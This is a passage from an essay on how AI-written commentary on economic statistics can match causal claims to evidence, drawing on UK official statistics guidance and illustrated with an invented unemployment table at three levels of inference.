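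The closest evidence that models can do this comes from Kim and colleagues, whose best results show that a model can report calculated values almost without error. But those values were not causal estimates and had no assumptions that the text had to preserve. The summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied suggest that a model might turn a result for one country over two years into "tax reforms raise unemployment", or into advice to repeal the reform. A program can check that the interval, period and assumption appear in the text.

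Checking the text cannot repair a bad analysis. Good analyses take time and need a suitable comparison, so a publisher will probably have them only for the most important movements in the data.

### Guidance for official statistics

Government statisticians also have to explain changes in data without claiming too much. The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) requires them to present figures impartially, describe uncertainty with "qualifying words, numbers or graphics", and point out potential misinterpretations. They must also check quality in proportion to the need and work with subject experts to provide context. Statistical releases must not include ministers' statements, so a minister who credits the stimulus with lower unemployment must do so elsewhere.

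These rules resemble several of the methods for AI commentary, especially separate fields and outside review. But neither the Code nor *Writing about data* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's current guide to commentary, has a specific rule on when a statistician may name a cause. Under that guide, analysts should explain the overall trend, compare it with other years or countries, and state the limitations.

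One of the guide's examples shows why a simple ban on causal verbs would be a mistake. It describes a fall in the number of birds as "driven mostly by steep declines in woodland and farmland birds". Here "driven" only describes an arithmetical contribution, as it does with energy prices and inflation. Another example recommends the sentence "This new policy will speed up applications", which states a predicted effect as a fact. The example is meant to teach concise writing, but a model that imitated it would also learn to state predictions without their uncertainty.

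The UK Statistics Authority's older *Standards for statistical reports* was more explicit. It recommended including "possible reasons, appropriately justified", where they might help, and describing special events that may have affected the figures. The Government Analysis Function has since archived it in favour of the Government Statistical Service's *Writing about statistics* (2019), which the 2025 guide then replaced. "Appropriately justified" is still a good rule for AI commentary, because it allows causes but requires the writer to justify them.

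The Government Analysis Function's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* adds that statisticians should explain how the limitations of their figures affect users' decisions. For the invented table, the explanation could be, "These figures cannot show whether ending the stimulus would raise unemployment." A finance minister would learn more from this than from a general reminder that correlation is not causation.

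### The cost of too much caution

A model under a strict "describe only" instruction would report the sudden rise in US unemployment in 2020 without mentioning the pandemic, even though the evidence for that explanation is overwhelming. The Government Statistical Service's *Writing About Statistics*, an older guide to first releases, warns that "without interpretation and context, numbers themselves mean very little".

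Readers who get no explanation may look for one elsewhere, possibly from a less careful source. Kim and colleagues found limited evidence that readers want more than a faithful list of facts. Ten people interested in investing rated two versions of the stock narratives. Their willingness to use the text averaged 2.80 out of 5 for the basic version and 3.35 for one that also described similar past periods. With only 20 ratings of each version, the difference could be due to chance.

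The popular addition also had little predictive value. When the researchers used similar past periods to estimate the next month's average share return, the typical error was 4.00 percentage points, compared with 4.04 for periods chosen at random. If the preference is real, careful commentary has to compete with context that readers like but that barely helps predict what comes next.

A publisher can match the strength of each causal claim to its evidence, so that caution about a weak explanation doesn't hide a well-supported one.

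### Three versions of the invented commentary

The original sentence was, "Unemployment jumped because of the recession, then fell thanks to government stimulus." A writer could replace it with any of the following, depending on the evidence available:

| Permitted inference | Evidence | Commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The summary table | Average unemployment rose from 5.0% in quarters 1–12 to 7.1% in quarters 13–20, then fell to 5.8% in quarters 21–32. The table has no information on the reasons. |
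| Possible causes | The table, GDP figures and dates of events | Average unemployment rose by 2.1 points from quarter 13, when exports collapsed and a tax reform began. Output fell for two quarters, which meets a common definition of a recession. Average unemployment fell by 1.3 points after stimulus spending began in quarter 20. The dates do not show how much any of these events contributed. |
| Estimated effects | All of the above and a comparison with a neighbouring country | Average unemployment rose by 2.1 points. It rose by 1.6 points in a neighbouring country with the same export slump and no tax reform. If the slump had the same effect in both countries, the reform added about 0.5 points, with a plausible range from −0.1 to 1.1. There is no similar estimate for the stimulus, so the reason for the later fall is uncertain. |

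The last version makes a causal claim about the rise but not about the fall. If economists later compare regions that received different amounts of stimulus money, the writer can revise the final sentence without changing the rest.
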